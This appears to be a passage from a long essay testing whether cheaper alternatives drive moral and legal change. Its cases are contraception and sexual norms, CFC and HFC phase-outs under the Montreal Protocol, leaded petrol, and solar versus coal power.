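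The timing of the sharpest changes also fits this explanation poorly. Between the late 1960s and the late 1970s the yearly risk of pregnancy fell only from 54 to 53 per cent, while both premarital sex and approval of it rose fast. Legal abortion may explain part of this. The Supreme Court legalised it nationally in 1973, which gave women another way to avoid an unwanted birth, and by 1979 just over half of the pregnancies Greenwood and Guner counted ended in abortion. They estimate that 66 per cent of teenage girls would have had premarital sex by 1990 with abortion freely available, and 51 per cent without it. But the same model predicts only 34 per cent for 1970, when the actual figure was already 51, and neither better contraception nor the 1973 ruling accounts for that gap.

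### The effect of the pill

Women's sexual behaviour was changing before American regulators approved the contraceptive pill in 1960, although the pill gets much of the credit for the sexual revolution. *The Decoupling of Sex and Marriage* (Wu, Martin and England, 2017) found that about half of American women born in the late 1930s and early 1940s had sex before marriage. According to History News Network, early surveys found a similar share among women who came of age in the 1920s. These figures count premarital sex at any age, and much of it was probably with a future husband. Among women born between 1933 and 1942 who had premarital sex by the age of 20, most had had only one partner.

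Unmarried women were also slow to adopt the pill. RH Reality Check's *The Pill and the Fertility Control Revolution* (2010) describes the historian Elaine Tyler May's finding that as late as 1972, three-quarters of sexually active young single women rarely or never used contraception. Greenwood and Guner estimate that without the pill, the share of girls with premarital sexual experience in 2002 would have been just one percentage point lower. They assume that everyone on the pill would otherwise have used another method. If some would have used nothing or abstained, the pill's effect was larger than they estimate.

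A fall in cost could still have come first, because latex made condoms much cheaper and better in the 1930s, before the pill. In 1850 a dozen had cost $5, equivalent to about $34 today relative to wages. The early history is therefore evidence against the pill as the cause, but not against contraception in general.

Differences between state laws allow a more careful test of the pill's effects. *The Power of the Pill* (Goldin and Katz, 2002) explains that most doctors thought they needed parental consent to prescribe contraceptives to minors, and in 1969 women in most states were minors until 21. States then lowered the age of majority at different times, so researchers can compare women of the same age who did and did not have legal access. Bailey's *More Power to the Pill* finds that access before 21 made a first birth before 22 less likely and drew more women into paid work.

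Later work has weakened some of these results. Myers (2017), in *The Power of Abortion Policy*, argues that comparisons like Bailey's must also account for abortion, which became available at about the same time. Myers thinks trends in sexual behaviour suggest that the pill fuelled the sexual revolution, but finds that abortion, rather than the pill, let large numbers of women delay marriage and motherhood. Deneault finds no robust effect of early access to birth control on women's education. These studies separate cause from coincidence better than national trends do, but they concentrate on births, marriage, work and schooling, and do not show whether legal access made anyone more approving of premarital sex.

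The pill was also partly a product of moral conviction. Hopster and colleagues recount how Margaret Sanger, who campaigned for decades for access to birth control, and the philanthropist Katharine McCormick helped fund the research. Activists wanted women to be able to enjoy sex without risking pregnancy, and some hoped to reduce abortions. Like the chimney-sweeping machine, the pill is an example of induced innovation. A small group's convictions helped produce a cheap technology, which made it easier for millions of people who didn't share those convictions to change their behaviour.

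### When the risk returned

The spread of HIV in the 1980s made sex more dangerous again, which offers a rough test of whether the new beliefs depended on low risk. According to *Changes in American Adults' Sexual Behavior and Attitudes, 1972-2012* (2015), the share of Americans who thought premarital sex "not wrong at all" rose from 29 per cent in the early 1970s to 42 per cent in the 1980s and 1990s, where it paused but did not fall back, and then to 58 per cent by 2010–12. Condom use at first premarital intercourse rose from 27 per cent in 1980–82 to 42 per cent in 1983–88. People seem to have responded to the new danger by taking precautions rather than by returning to the old prohibition. The test is mild, because condoms kept the risk of ignoring that prohibition fairly low.

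Danaher describes a harsher reversal with painkillers. In 1996 Purdue Pharma launched OxyContin, a slow-release opioid that was supposed to relieve pain with little risk of addiction. Doctors prescribed it more freely, and the stigma of taking opioids began to fade. When addiction and deaths rose sharply, the stigma returned and people condemned the company's owners. Danaher calls this account speculative, but it suggests that people can stop tolerating a behavior when the technology that was supposed to make it safe fails to do so.

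### Progress or loss

Many people regard the decline of the old sexual morality as progress. The old morality had exposed couples to public whipping and unmarried mothers to destitution. Under English common law, an illegitimate child could not inherit from either parent or claim support from them. The American writer and politician Clare Boothe Luce celebrated the modern woman as "at last free as a man is free" to control her body and pursue a career. Hopster and colleagues point out that this freedom has also burdened women, who often bear sole responsibility for contraception and suffer the pill's side effects.

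Others see a moral loss. The Catholic Education Resource Center's *Five Paradoxes of the Sexual Revolution, Part I* argues that contraception leads couples into sexual relationships they would otherwise have avoided, and that its failures then create demand for abortion. The first part of this argument is consistent with the economists' findings. In the basic model of Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues, the share of girls who become pregnant by 19 rises from 11.7 to 13.1 per cent, because the risk to each sexually active girl falls by just over half but well over twice as many girls are sexually active. Births outside marriage rose from 3 per cent of American births in 1920 to 33 per cent in 1999. But not all of these births were unwanted, and they harmed mothers and children less once the stigma and legal penalties had faded.

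The disagreement depends largely on what the prohibition was for. If its only purpose was to prevent births that would ruin mothers and children, people had good reason to relax it when contraception reduced that danger. If chastity also matters for its own sake, as many religious people believe, then contraception removed a practical reason for a true belief, and many people gave up the belief as well. Data on what people do and think cannot show which view is right.

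### Why the norm against adultery survived

Contraception also reduced the risk of pregnancy from affairs, but it did not make adultery respectable. In 2003, 93 per cent of Americans told Gallup that affairs were morally wrong (*Current Views on Premarital, Extramarital Sex*). NORC, which runs a long-standing national survey, found that in 2012 Americans under 35 were 21 percentage points more permissive than those over 65 about premarital sex, but one point less permissive about extramarital sex.

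The obvious explanation for the continued disapproval of affairs is that they betray a spouse, however good the contraception. Contraception was therefore not enough to end sexual norms in general. It is also unlikely to be the only reason the norm against premarital sex weakened. Downey shows in *Sexual morality* that opposition to same-sex relations has fallen substantially over the past fifty years, although those relations never carried a risk of pregnancy. Hopster and colleagues suggest that contraception contributed indirectly, because once people accepted sex without reproduction, it was harder to condemn gay couples for being unable to conceive. Growing individualism might also explain both changes.

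Making an act easier or safer can thus weaken a moral norm as well as help people live up to one. The norms that a new technology is most likely to weaken are probably those that people defend mainly by pointing to a danger it removes.

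## Refrigerants and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Manufacturers began using them in refrigerators in 1928 to replace gases that were poisonous or caught fire, and later put them in spray cans, foams, air conditioners and cleaning fluids for electronics. CFCs are cheap and very stable, but their stability lets them drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases their chlorine. Chlorine converts ozone into ordinary oxygen without being used up, so a single atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. The ozone layer shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation, so thinning it causes more skin cancer and cataracts.

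Governments have since agreed to end production of CFCs, and many people believe they could do so because a good substitute was already available. Patents make it possible to check this, since they show when companies worked on the replacements and how hard. Reformers had helped to produce the chimney-sweeping machine and the pill, but nobody measured how much inventive effort their pressure prompted in those cases.

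### From spray cans to a treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs could destroy ozone. This was still only a theory when consumers began to avoid spray cans. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how Johnson Wax, a maker of household products, announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. Other companies followed, putting at risk up to a quarter of the CFC business of DuPont, the largest producer. The United States then banned CFC sprays from 1978, and Canada, Switzerland and the Scandinavian countries passed similar bans.

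Shoppers gave up very little, since pump sprays and roll-on deodorants did the same job. Producers lost more, because their American factories now had too much capacity and they could not raise the price of CFCs faster than inflation for more than a decade.

Refrigerators and air conditioners had no such easy alternative. DuPont's scientists had identified several possible replacements by the late 1970s, but all were too toxic or too expensive. In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to extend the limits beyond sprays, and DuPont helped found a trade association, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to oppose this. The threat of further limits soon passed, because new scientific reports lowered the expected loss of ozone to between 2 and 4 per cent and the Reagan administration disliked regulation. DuPont stopped paying for research on replacements. Richard Heckert,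 later its chairman, explained that "the substitutes could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

In 1985 British scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, a far larger and faster loss than anyone had predicted. CFC use was also growing again, because growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foams had more than offset the decline in aerosol sprays. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists began a review, which concluded that further growth in CFC use would cause significant ozone loss. Late that summer the alliance accepted mild international limits, roughly a freeze at current levels, and DuPont publicly did the same.

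In September 1987 the countries that signed the Montreal Protocol agreed to halve their production and use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s and to restrict trade with countries that stayed out. In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the Northern Hemisphere, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 replaced the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out and added more chemicals. According to the United Nations' Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances.

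### What DuPont stood to gain

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont supported international limits largely because it expected to profit from them. CFCs had become a commodity with thin margins. The replacements would be harder to make, so only a few large companies could supply them, and DuPont expected them to sell for five to ten times as much. Customers could afford this because the refrigerant was a small part of the price of the product. If a £400 refrigerator contains £2 worth of CFCs, for example, a replacement that costs eight times as much adds £14, or 3.5 per cent, to the price.

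Some observers go further and argue that DuPont could no longer use patents to protect CFCs from competitors but could hope to patent replacements such as HFC-134a, which became the car industry's choice for air conditioning. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that expiring patents had not influenced the decision. They had an obvious reason to say so, but the dates support them, since the basic patents on a product sold since 1928 must have run out long before 1986. No one held many patents on HFC-134a by then either. The economist Eugenie Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, finds about one American patent a year mentioning HFC-134a before 1987, and about 30 a year between 1987 and 1990.

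Ted Parson, a law professor who wrote a history of ozone policy, rejects the view that falling costs came first. He told the online magazine Grist that industry shifted in 1986 in response to the science, and that available alternatives played no part. DuPont had done no further research since about 1980. At an EPA workshop in mid-1986, the company repeated its 1979 assessment that replacements were possible in principle but would cost at least twice as much as CFCs and need ten years of work. Most people in 1979 had concluded from this that the task was close to hopeless. In 1986, with some encouragement from environmentalists and EPA officials, they concluded that several years of work and a higher price would probably produce something usable.

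People's estimate of the cost had therefore fallen, although the technology had not changed. Blunden's account treats this kind of shift as important, but Parson thinks it helped the negotiations only a little. Companies that had cautiously accepted a freeze protested loudly against a 50 per cent cut and insisted that the alternatives were unproven. Parson says that the crucial technical advances began in early 1988, after the treaty, and that companies pursued them because of the threat of regulation.

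The two accounts disagree more about DuPont's motives than about the order of events. Maxwell and Briscoe describe the company's early progress on substitutes as limited. Parson traces the popular story that DuPont made a secret breakthrough to a 1993 paper based on interviews with executives at ICI, its British rival. Maxwell seems to have written that paper with another colleague. By 1997 Maxwell and Briscoe were saying only that European producers had feared a breakthrough.

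Even on their reading, the law had to come first. No customer would pay several times as much for a replacement while CFCs were still on sale, so DuPont could expect a profit only if governments restricted CFCs. The prospect of profit helps explain why a powerful company stopped resisting, but it does not show that a fall in cost led to the law. DuPont also had much less at stake than southern planters had in slavery, since, as Dugoua notes, CFCs brought in only 2.2 per cent of the company's revenue in 1986.

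### Counting patents before and after 1987

Substitutes for CFCs were only partly ready in 1987. Chemists knew that a good replacement would resemble a CFC but contain less chlorine. The refrigerant CFC-12 has two chlorine atoms. Replacing one with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, which does less damage to ozone, and replacing both gives HFC-32, which does none. Patents on such compounds go back to the 1930s, and companies were already producing HCFC-22 on a large scale. For most uses, however, they still had to find out whether the replacements were toxic, how to make them cheaply in bulk and how to adapt existing equipment.

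Dugoua tested whether the treaty prompted this work, starting with 14 molecules that experts considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. Dugoua collected every English name for each molecule (HCFC-22 has 39 other names) and searched for them in the texts of some 2.6 million American patents and 1.8 million scientific articles. At least one of the molecules appeared in 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles. The yearly numbers were low and nearly flat until 1987, then rose steeply.

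A rise after 1987 might only mean that chemists were publishing and patenting more of everything. Dugoua therefore compares the substitutes with industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone, from an American list of hazardous air pollutants that includes benzene and formaldehyde. Patents on the two groups fall into similar technical classes. Dugoua picks the 28 molecules on this list whose counts of papers and patents followed the trend most similar to that of the substitutes before 1987, and subtracts their later growth from that of the substitutes. If patents on an average substitute rose by ten a year and those on an average comparison molecule by three, Dugoua would attribute the difference of seven to the treaty. Dugoua also adjusts for differences in subject matter, which an algorithm infers from the words in each document.

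A second method treats all 14 substitutes as one molecule and compares it with an artificial one. The artificial molecule is a weighted mix of real comparison molecules, built so that its counts tracked those of the substitutes up to 1985.

| Method | Extra patents a year, 1988–92 | Extra articles a year, 1988–95 |
|---|---|---|
| Average substitute against 28 similar molecules | 21 (almost 400% more) | 13 (576% more) |
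| All 14 substitutes together against the weighted mix | 84 (135% more) | 49 (177% more) |

The second row is more reliable because the first method counts a patent once for each substitute it mentions, and more than a third of the patents mention several. Even by the lower estimate, patenting more than doubled.

Dugoua's monthly patent counts give little sign that companies had done the research earlier and kept it secret. If they had, they should have rushed to the patent office once the treaty made their knowledge valuable, because any delay risked letting a competitor file first. Instead, patenting rose gradually, and the rise became statistically clear in 1989. Of the 566 firms that patented on the substitutes after 1987, 87 per cent had never done so before. DuPont and another American producer, Allied, may have had a head start, since within weeks of the signing they filed some patents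 that later inventors cited heavily, but most of the two companies' work came after 1989.

The test cannot separate the treaty's effect from that of other events in those years. The estimates include the effects of later amendments and the national laws that carried them out. An alarming scientific report also came out in March 1988, soon after the signing, and might have prompted research by swaying public opinion. To check this, Dugoua looks separately at six substitutes with purely industrial uses, such as large chillers, where consumers could not put pressure on companies. Patents on almost all of them rose just as sharply. This makes consumer boycotts an unlikely cause, but the report could still have led companies to expect stricter rules.

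Patents also measure effort, not price. But together with Parson's history, they make this case the best evidence so far that induced innovation can happen on a large scale. Companies dropped the substitutes when the threat of regulation faded and took them up again when it returned.

### Do countries sign only cheap treaties?

A well-known theory implies that the treaty should have achieved very little. The economist Scott Barrett argued in 1994 that countries will form a large, stable agreement to cut pollution only when cutting it costs them little, in which case they would have made most of the cuts anyway.

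An invented example shows the difficulty. Ten countries can each make a cut that brings every one of them a benefit worth 2. If the cut costs 5, all ten would be better off if everyone made it, since each would pay 5 and receive 20. But a country that drops out saves 5 and loses only 2, so a treaty among all ten would collapse. If the cut costs 1, each country gains by making it even if no other country does, and a treaty adds almost nothing. On this view, the Montreal Protocol succeeded because each country's own cuts cost it less than the benefit it got from them.

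Dugoua replies that the theory treats the cost as fixed. Suppose half of the cut is cheap and the other half expensive. Countries agree to the cheap half, and their companies learn from making it how to do the rest for less, so a few years later the countries can afford the other half. This fits the history, in which negotiators tried and failed to agree on a full ban in 1987 but their successors agreed on one in 1990. The trade restrictions also mattered, because they raised the cost of staying outside the treaty and convinced companies that the rules would last.

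All of this evidence is consistent with Barrett's view if governments signed because they *expected* the cost to be low. A 1987 EPA study had found that the benefits to the United States, mostly from avoided cancers, far outweighed the cost to industry. Dugoua largely agrees, and describes the first targets as what industry thought it could achieve with enough investment.

The reply supports part of the cost-first account, since expected costs probably did limit what governments would accept in 1987. But those expectations did not guarantee the treaty. Britain, the main European opponent, had just finished its turn in the rotating presidency of the European Community, and President Reagan, who had twice had skin cancers removed, unexpectedly overruled members of his own administration who opposed the treaty.

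### Methyl bromide

The same treaty also covers methyl bromide, a gas that was much harder to give up. Farmers pumped it into the soil before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. It killed worms, fungi and weeds in one treatment, but it also damages the ozone layer. Governments added it to the treaty in 1992 and later agreed that rich countries should end most uses by 2005 and developing countries by 2015.

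Refrigerators work about as well with a different gas, but no single substitute did everything that methyl bromide did. Although the chemical was a small part of a strawberry grower's budget, an inferior replacement could put a whole crop at risk. Governments therefore allowed exemptions for "critical uses" that had no technically and economically feasible alternative. For 2005, when use was supposed to end, the United States obtained exemptions for more than a third of what it had used in 1991, and some Californian strawberry growers kept theirs until 2016. One promising substitute, methyl iodide, was so toxic that its maker withdrew it from the American market in 2012 after public protests. Fumigation to keep pests out of traded goods remains exempt altogether.

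The reason for acting, the treaty and most of the governments were the same as for CFCs, so the difference in cost probably explains much of the difference in pace. Governments set a deadline despite growers' losses, but those losses delayed compliance by about a decade. This supports the modest claim that low costs speed up change. It also shows the limits of induced innovation, because a deadline creates a reason to look for a substitute but does not guarantee that anyone will find a good one.

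### The substitutes become the problem

HFCs contain no chlorine and do not harm ozone, but weight for weight they can warm the climate hundreds or thousands of times as much as carbon dioxide. Some car executives were worried about this by the early 1990s. HFC use grew as companies replaced CFCs and people bought more air conditioners, and by 2016 it was increasing by 10 to 15 per cent a year.

That October, governments meeting in the Rwandan capital extended the ozone treaty to HFCs. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) sets out the terms. Rich countries began cutting in 2019 and must cut by 85 per cent by 2036. Most developing countries started in 2024 and must cut by 80 per cent by 2045, while a smaller group starts in 2028 and must cut by 85 per cent by 2047. World production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. By November 2026, 176 of the treaty's 198 parties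 had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

Negotiators knew that substitutes already existed for many uses of HFCs, though not all, so this second agreement fits the cost-first account better than the first. American manufacturers again had something to gain. In 2018 their trade groups published a study predicting that ratification would create 33,000 jobs, and they backed the law to reduce HFCs that President Trump signed in 2020.

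The same president's second administration has since loosened the rules made under that law, announcing the plan in March 2025 and completing it in May 2026 with the EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026). Until 2032, new supermarket cooling systems may use refrigerants with up to 1,400 times the warming effect of carbon dioxide, up from an earlier limit of 150 or 300. Chip makers, cold stores and some other users also get more time or looser limits. The agency argues that the old rules forced expensive technology on consumers and raised food prices.

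The EPA estimates that its rollback of refrigerant rules will save $976 million on equipment through 2050. Inside Climate News' *EPA Rollbacks Could Raise AC, Refrigeration Costs Despite Promise of Lower Prices* reports the agency's estimate that the change will also add emissions equivalent to 68 million tonnes of carbon dioxide over the same period. That is a saving of about $14 for each extra tonne. The actual saving may be smaller, because the law still limits the supply of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) and greater demand could raise their price. The agency did not include this effect in its total.

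Manufacturers of refrigerants and cooling equipment oppose the change because they have already paid for new production lines. Two of their associations sued the EPA in June (Cheuk, 2026, *Industry groups ask DC Circuit to fast-track lawsuit over HFC rollback*). DuPont helped set up one of them, the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy, under a different name in 1980 to fight limits on CFCs. The environmental group NRDC is suing too. However, one manufacturer, Alta Refrigeration, is suing because it thinks the agency did not loosen the rules enough (McKenna, 2026, *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer*).

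Once companies have invested in a substitute, many of them lose money if the law is relaxed, so companies that once delayed a reform can help to protect it. That protection may not last, since Trump has said he also wants to repeal the 2020 law. He also said at the White House that the changes would not affect the environment, despite the EPA's own projection. The motivated-belief model predicts such denials when people come to see a rule as expensive, although a politician may have other reasons for making them.

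### Did any moral belief change?

Law and practice changed almost everywhere, but it is hard to name a moral belief that changed with them. People in 1970 already thought it wrong to give strangers cancer, and after 1974 they learned that their spray cans might be causing it. Slaveholders, by contrast, knew what they were doing to the people they owned, and abolitionists had to convince the public that it was intolerable.

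Most people could also support the phase-out from self-interest, because a thinner ozone layer threatened them and their children. The shoppers who gave up spray cans in 1975 acted before the science was settled, and some surely felt a duty to. But they gave up very little, and demand for refrigerators and car air conditioners kept growing.

The clearest moral argument in the negotiations was about who should pay. Developing countries pointed out in 1990 that rich countries used more than 80 per cent of the world's CFCs and had caused the problem. Rich countries agreed to set up a fund to help developing countries switch away from CFCs. They also had a practical reason to do so, because rising CFC use in countries outside the treaty could have undone their own cuts.

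Thirty-six years later, the fund still exists and now also pays for the move away from HFCs. In early November 2026, allAfrica reported an expert panel's estimate that the fund would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027–29. Governments settled on $695 million, nearly half of it left over from earlier years.

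## Leaded petrol and coal power

Governments agreed to end CFC production sixteen years after chemists first warned about the chemicals. Scientists warned against leaded petrol before it went on sale in 1923, and engineers already knew of alternatives, but the last country to sell it stopped only in 2021. Coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate, is still widely used even though new solar and wind farms now usually produce cheaper electricity than new coal plants.

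### Warnings and alternatives in the 1920s

Petrol that ignites too early in an engine causes "knock", which wastes power. In December 1921 researchers at General Motors (GM) found that two to four grams of tetraethyl lead prevented knock in a gallon of petrol, for about a penny. As Kovarik recounts in *ETHYL* (2005), scientists at Yale, Harvard and MIT warned GM that the compound was dangerous. One chemist who had worked on it for years called it "a creeping and malicious poison". When the US Public Health Service asked whether it might threaten the public, Thomas Midgley, who led the research, replied that GM had considered the question seriously but had no experimental data.

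In October 1924, workers making the lead additive for petrol at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey hallucinated and became violent, and at least five died. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned leaded petrol. At a federal conference in May 1925, GM and Standard Oil argued that they had no alternative to lead. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard expert on industrial disease, told GM's head of research that there were "thousands of things better than lead to put into gasoline".

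The companies knew of several alternatives to lead. Engadget's *Hitting the Books* mentions a report from July 1918, prepared with the US Army and the Bureau of Mines, that listed ethyl alcohol and benzene among the fuels that did not knock. Petrol with 10 to 20 per cent alcohol worked as well as leaded petrol, and about two dozen industrial countries used such blends. Benzene is itself toxic, but Standard Oil was already selling a benzene blend around Washington, and one of its executives privately rated it as good as leaded petrol or better.

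However, lead was cheaper and promised large profits. Midgley estimated in 1923 that GM could earn three cents a gallon on a fifth of the petrol market, or about $36 million a year. Giving up lead would have cost the companies a great deal but motorists only a little. The companies pleaded necessity, the excuse Blunden describes, but they can hardly have believed it.

In January 1926 a panel of medical experts found "no good grounds" for a ban on leaded petrol at that time. The panel had worked for only a few months and relied partly on the companies' own estimate of how much lead stayed inside the engine. For most of the next fifty years, about 90 per cent of American petrol contained lead. When companies went to court over new limits in 1974, none of the lawyers had heard of the earlier controversy.

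Newell and Rogers (2003), in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*, say that refiners used lead because it was cheap and because people did not know the danger. Cost is the stronger reason, because everyone involved knew that lead was a poison. Nobody had shown how much harm the small amounts in exhaust fumes did, but independent researchers did not measure lead levels in the streets until the 1960s.

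### What got the lead out

The American phase-out of leaded petrol began largely to protect catalytic converters, which remove several pollutants other than lead from exhaust. Carmakers fitted them from the 1975 model year to meet the Clean Air Act of 1970. Lead ruins converters, so the EPA made petrol stations offer unleaded fuel. Sales of leaded petrol then fell as people scrapped their older cars, and Newell and Rogers attribute much of the eventual phase-out to this turnover.

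Evidence on health sped up the phase-out of leaded petrol. A national survey in the late 1970s found that the level of lead in Americans' blood rose every summer, when people drove more, and fell over the years as refiners used less lead. Researchers also changed the isotopes of the lead in petrol so they could trace it in people's blood. Both methods suggested that petrol was the source of about half the lead in an average person's blood.

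The EPA cut the limit on lead in leaded petrol from 1.10 grams per gallon to 0.50 in July 1985 and 0.10 in January 1986. *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985), prepared for the agency, gave these main estimates of the costs and benefits for 1986:

| Effect of the rule in 1986 | Millions of dollars (1983 prices) |
|---|---|
| Children's medical care and special schooling avoided | 600 |
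| Less pollution from cars with ruined converters | 222 |
| Lower car maintenance costs | 914 |
| Better fuel economy | 187 |
| Extra cost of refining | −608 |
| Net benefit | about 1,315 |

The figure for children is about $3,500 for each of the 172,000 children whom the rule would keep below the official danger level. It leaves out any lasting damage to their health or intelligence. Schwartz and colleagues also estimated benefits of $5.9 billion from lower blood pressure in men, but the EPA did not rely on that evidence because it was so new. The EPA later reviewed 15 of its cost-benefit analyses and found that the one on leaded petrol had led to the largest gain in net benefits.

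Every alternative still cost refiners more than lead, so no cheaper additive had prompted the rule. Yet leaded petrol survived into the 1980s even though replacing it by then would have saved the country money, since the savings on maintenance alone were larger than the extra cost of refining. Motorists as a group were losing money on leaded petrol, probably without realising it, because they saw the lower price at the pump but had no reason to blame lead for a corroded exhaust. The same may not have been true in the 1920s, when engines and refineries were different.

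The companies that made lead additives tried to reverse the limits in 1978, 1982 and 1985, according to the Environmental Defense Fund (2011), an advocacy group. Most refiners had supported the additive makers, and in 1981 the Reagan administration seemed ready to relax the rules. But by then some large refiners had invested in equipment for making high-octane petrol without lead. As Loeb explains in *Leading the Charge*, they decided that they would lose more than they gained from weaker rules, which would help competitors who had not invested. Public opinion was also firmly against relaxing the limits, and in 1982 the EPA tightened them.

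The agency made this easier for small refineries by letting companies trade lead allowances. With a limit of 1.1 grams per gallon, a refinery that used 0.9 grams could sell the unused 0.2 to one of the same size that used 1.3. Companies that had invested early could profit from the limit, and those that could not yet afford new equipment could pay for more time to comply.

The United States banned lead in petrol for cars in 1996, and Europe had done so by 2000. The UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) reports that 117 countries still used leaded petrol in 2002. Sub-Saharan Africa stopped using it in 2006, and Algeria became the last country to stop in July 2021. UNEP's campaign helped pay for refinery upgrades and publicised the lead in people's blood, so it both lowered the cost of the change and gave people reasons to want it.

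As with refrigerants, people learned of a harm rather than adopting a new moral principle. Many drivers did not act on this knowledge when doing so cost them money. In 1983 about 16 per cent of cars that needed unleaded petrol were running on leaded, which was cheaper at the pump. The 1985 rule was expected to stop most of this by making leaded petrol more expensive to produce than unleaded.

### The price of clean power

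Solar power once cost far more than coal power, whereas the alternatives to lead never cost much more than lead. The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) publishes yearly figures for the average cost of electricity over a plant's lifetime, including construction and finance, most recently in *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026).

| Technology | World average cost in 2025 | Change since 2010 |
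|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | $44 per megawatt-hour | −89% |
| Onshore wind | $33 per megawatt-hour | −71% |
| Offshore wind | $78 per megawatt-hour | −63% |
| Large four-hour batteries | $140 per kilowatt-hour of storage | about −95% |

More than 90 per cent of the large renewable projects that opened in 2025 produced electricity for less than the cheapest new fossil-fuel alternative. Batteries increasingly make solar power available at night. pv magazine's *Firm solar and storage costs fall to $54/MWh, says IRENA* (2026) puts the cost of round-the-clock solar power in very sunny regions at $54 to $82 per megawatt-hour, compared with $70 to $85 for new coal power in China.

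These comparisons are between new plants, but many coal plants already exist. Suppose a new coal plant would have to charge $75 per megawatt-hour, a new solar farm would charge $44, and an old coal plant spends $30 on fuel and upkeep. Nobody would build the new coal plant, but replacing the old one with solar would still cost an extra $14 per megawatt-hour. Cheap solar power can stop people from building coal plants long before it gives them a financial reason to close the ones they have.

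### Who paid for the fall in price

Solar power became cheap partly because some governments supported it when it was expensive. Germany began to fund research into renewable energy after the oil crisis of the 1970s, spending about €10 million in 1974 and €150 million in 1982. But its main response was to promote coal and nuclear power. *Three decades of renewable electricity policy in Germany* (2022) describes the support for renewables as "chiefly a concession to dissenters". Funding had fallen to €82 million by 1986, and the government planned further cuts but dropped them after the nuclear accident at Chernobyl that year.

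In 1990 members of the German parliament introduced a law that the government did not want, and it passed with no votes against. It required electricity companies to buy renewable power at a fixed share of the price households paid, which was 90 per cent for wind and solar. In 2000 a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens replaced it with a more generous law. Clean Energy Wire traces the whole policy to decades of grassroots protest, the rise of the Green party and concern about the climate.

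In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik develop a way to work out why solar panels became cheaper. They write the cost of a panel as a formula and calculate how much each part of the formula contributed to the change. Suppose a square metre of panel costs $100 and produces 100 watts, or $1 per watt. If the price per square metre falls to $60 and the output doubles, the cost per watt falls to 30 cents. The higher output alone would have cut it to 50 cents, and the lower price alone to 60 cents.

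In the data, better conversion of sunlight into electricity was the largest single improvement in the solar panels themselves. According to MIT News, the researchers also found that government policies to expand the market played a critical role. Larger markets gave companies a reason to build bigger factories and improve their products.

Moral conviction therefore helped to lower the cost, as it did with the chimney-sweeping machine and the pill. But governments also wanted to import less fuel and create jobs, and the price of solar panels fell by another two-thirds between 2022 and 2024 mainly because Chinese manufacturers built so many factories that competition forced prices down almost to the cost of production. Many of the German campaigners were also at least as worried about nuclear power as about coal, so the conviction that helped to make solar power cheap was not always that burning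 coal is wrong.

### Did climate concern follow?

Americans' concern about the climate did not grow steadily as clean power became cheaper. It should have if lower prices make people more willing to admit that fossil fuels do harm. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who worried "a great deal" about global warming fell from 41 per cent in 2007 to 25 per cent in 2011, while the price of solar panels was falling steeply. The share then rose to 45 per cent in 2017. Democrats and Republicans also moved further apart on the issue, although they could buy the same panels at the same prices.

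The early drop is not decisive evidence against the motivated-belief model. The model predicts that people change their minds after they start using a substitute, and solar panels supplied well under 1 per cent of American electricity in 2011. A severe recession had also given people more immediate worries. But the model does not explain why the parties diverged. Party loyalty seems to have affected opinion much more than the price of electricity did.

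The record on law is also mixed. Countries added more than 690 gigawatts of renewable capacity in 2025, about a fifth more than in 2024. Geo News' *Renewables hit record in 2025, but world must move faster* (2026) reports that the United Nations' climate chief credited the "brute power of market forces" with making the shift irreversible. Yet Carbon Brief's *IEA: Fossil-fuel use will peak before 2030* reports that the International Energy Agency (IEA) had raised its near-term forecast of coal use by around 6 per cent the previous autumn. Under pressure from the Trump administration, the agency also brought back a scenario in which governments do nothing beyond their existing laws and the world warms by 2.9°C by 2100.

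The United States has gone furthest in reversing its policies. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the country's second withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement. That July, Congress cut back the Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 law that subsidised clean power and the factories that supply it. Worldwide investment in clean-technology manufacturing has fallen by about half since 2023, which Dardour and colleagues attribute partly to this rollback and to China's efforts to reduce its surplus of solar factories.

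Supporters of the 2022 law had hoped that new factories would give companies and workers a reason to defend it, as the large refiners' investments had done for the limits on lead. Much of the new investment went to districts that Republicans represented, but nearly all of those Republicans voted for the cuts. One explanation is that the refiners sold both kinds of petrol, so once they had bought the equipment, they could give up lead and keep their customers. Only the additive makers and some small refineries still had much to lose. Coal-mining companies have no such replacement to sell, so they have every reason to keep fighting the move to solar power. The new factories had also had only three years to win political support.

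### Clean power with and without conviction

Comparing Germany and China suggests that clean power can grow with or without a moral movement. Germany supported solar power when it was very expensive, and still pays about $65 per megawatt-hour for it, compared with $36 in China. China had no protest movement comparable to Germany's, but its government had strong industrial reasons to invest. China now builds close to two-thirds of the world's new solar capacity, though it still gets more of its electricity from coal than from renewables.

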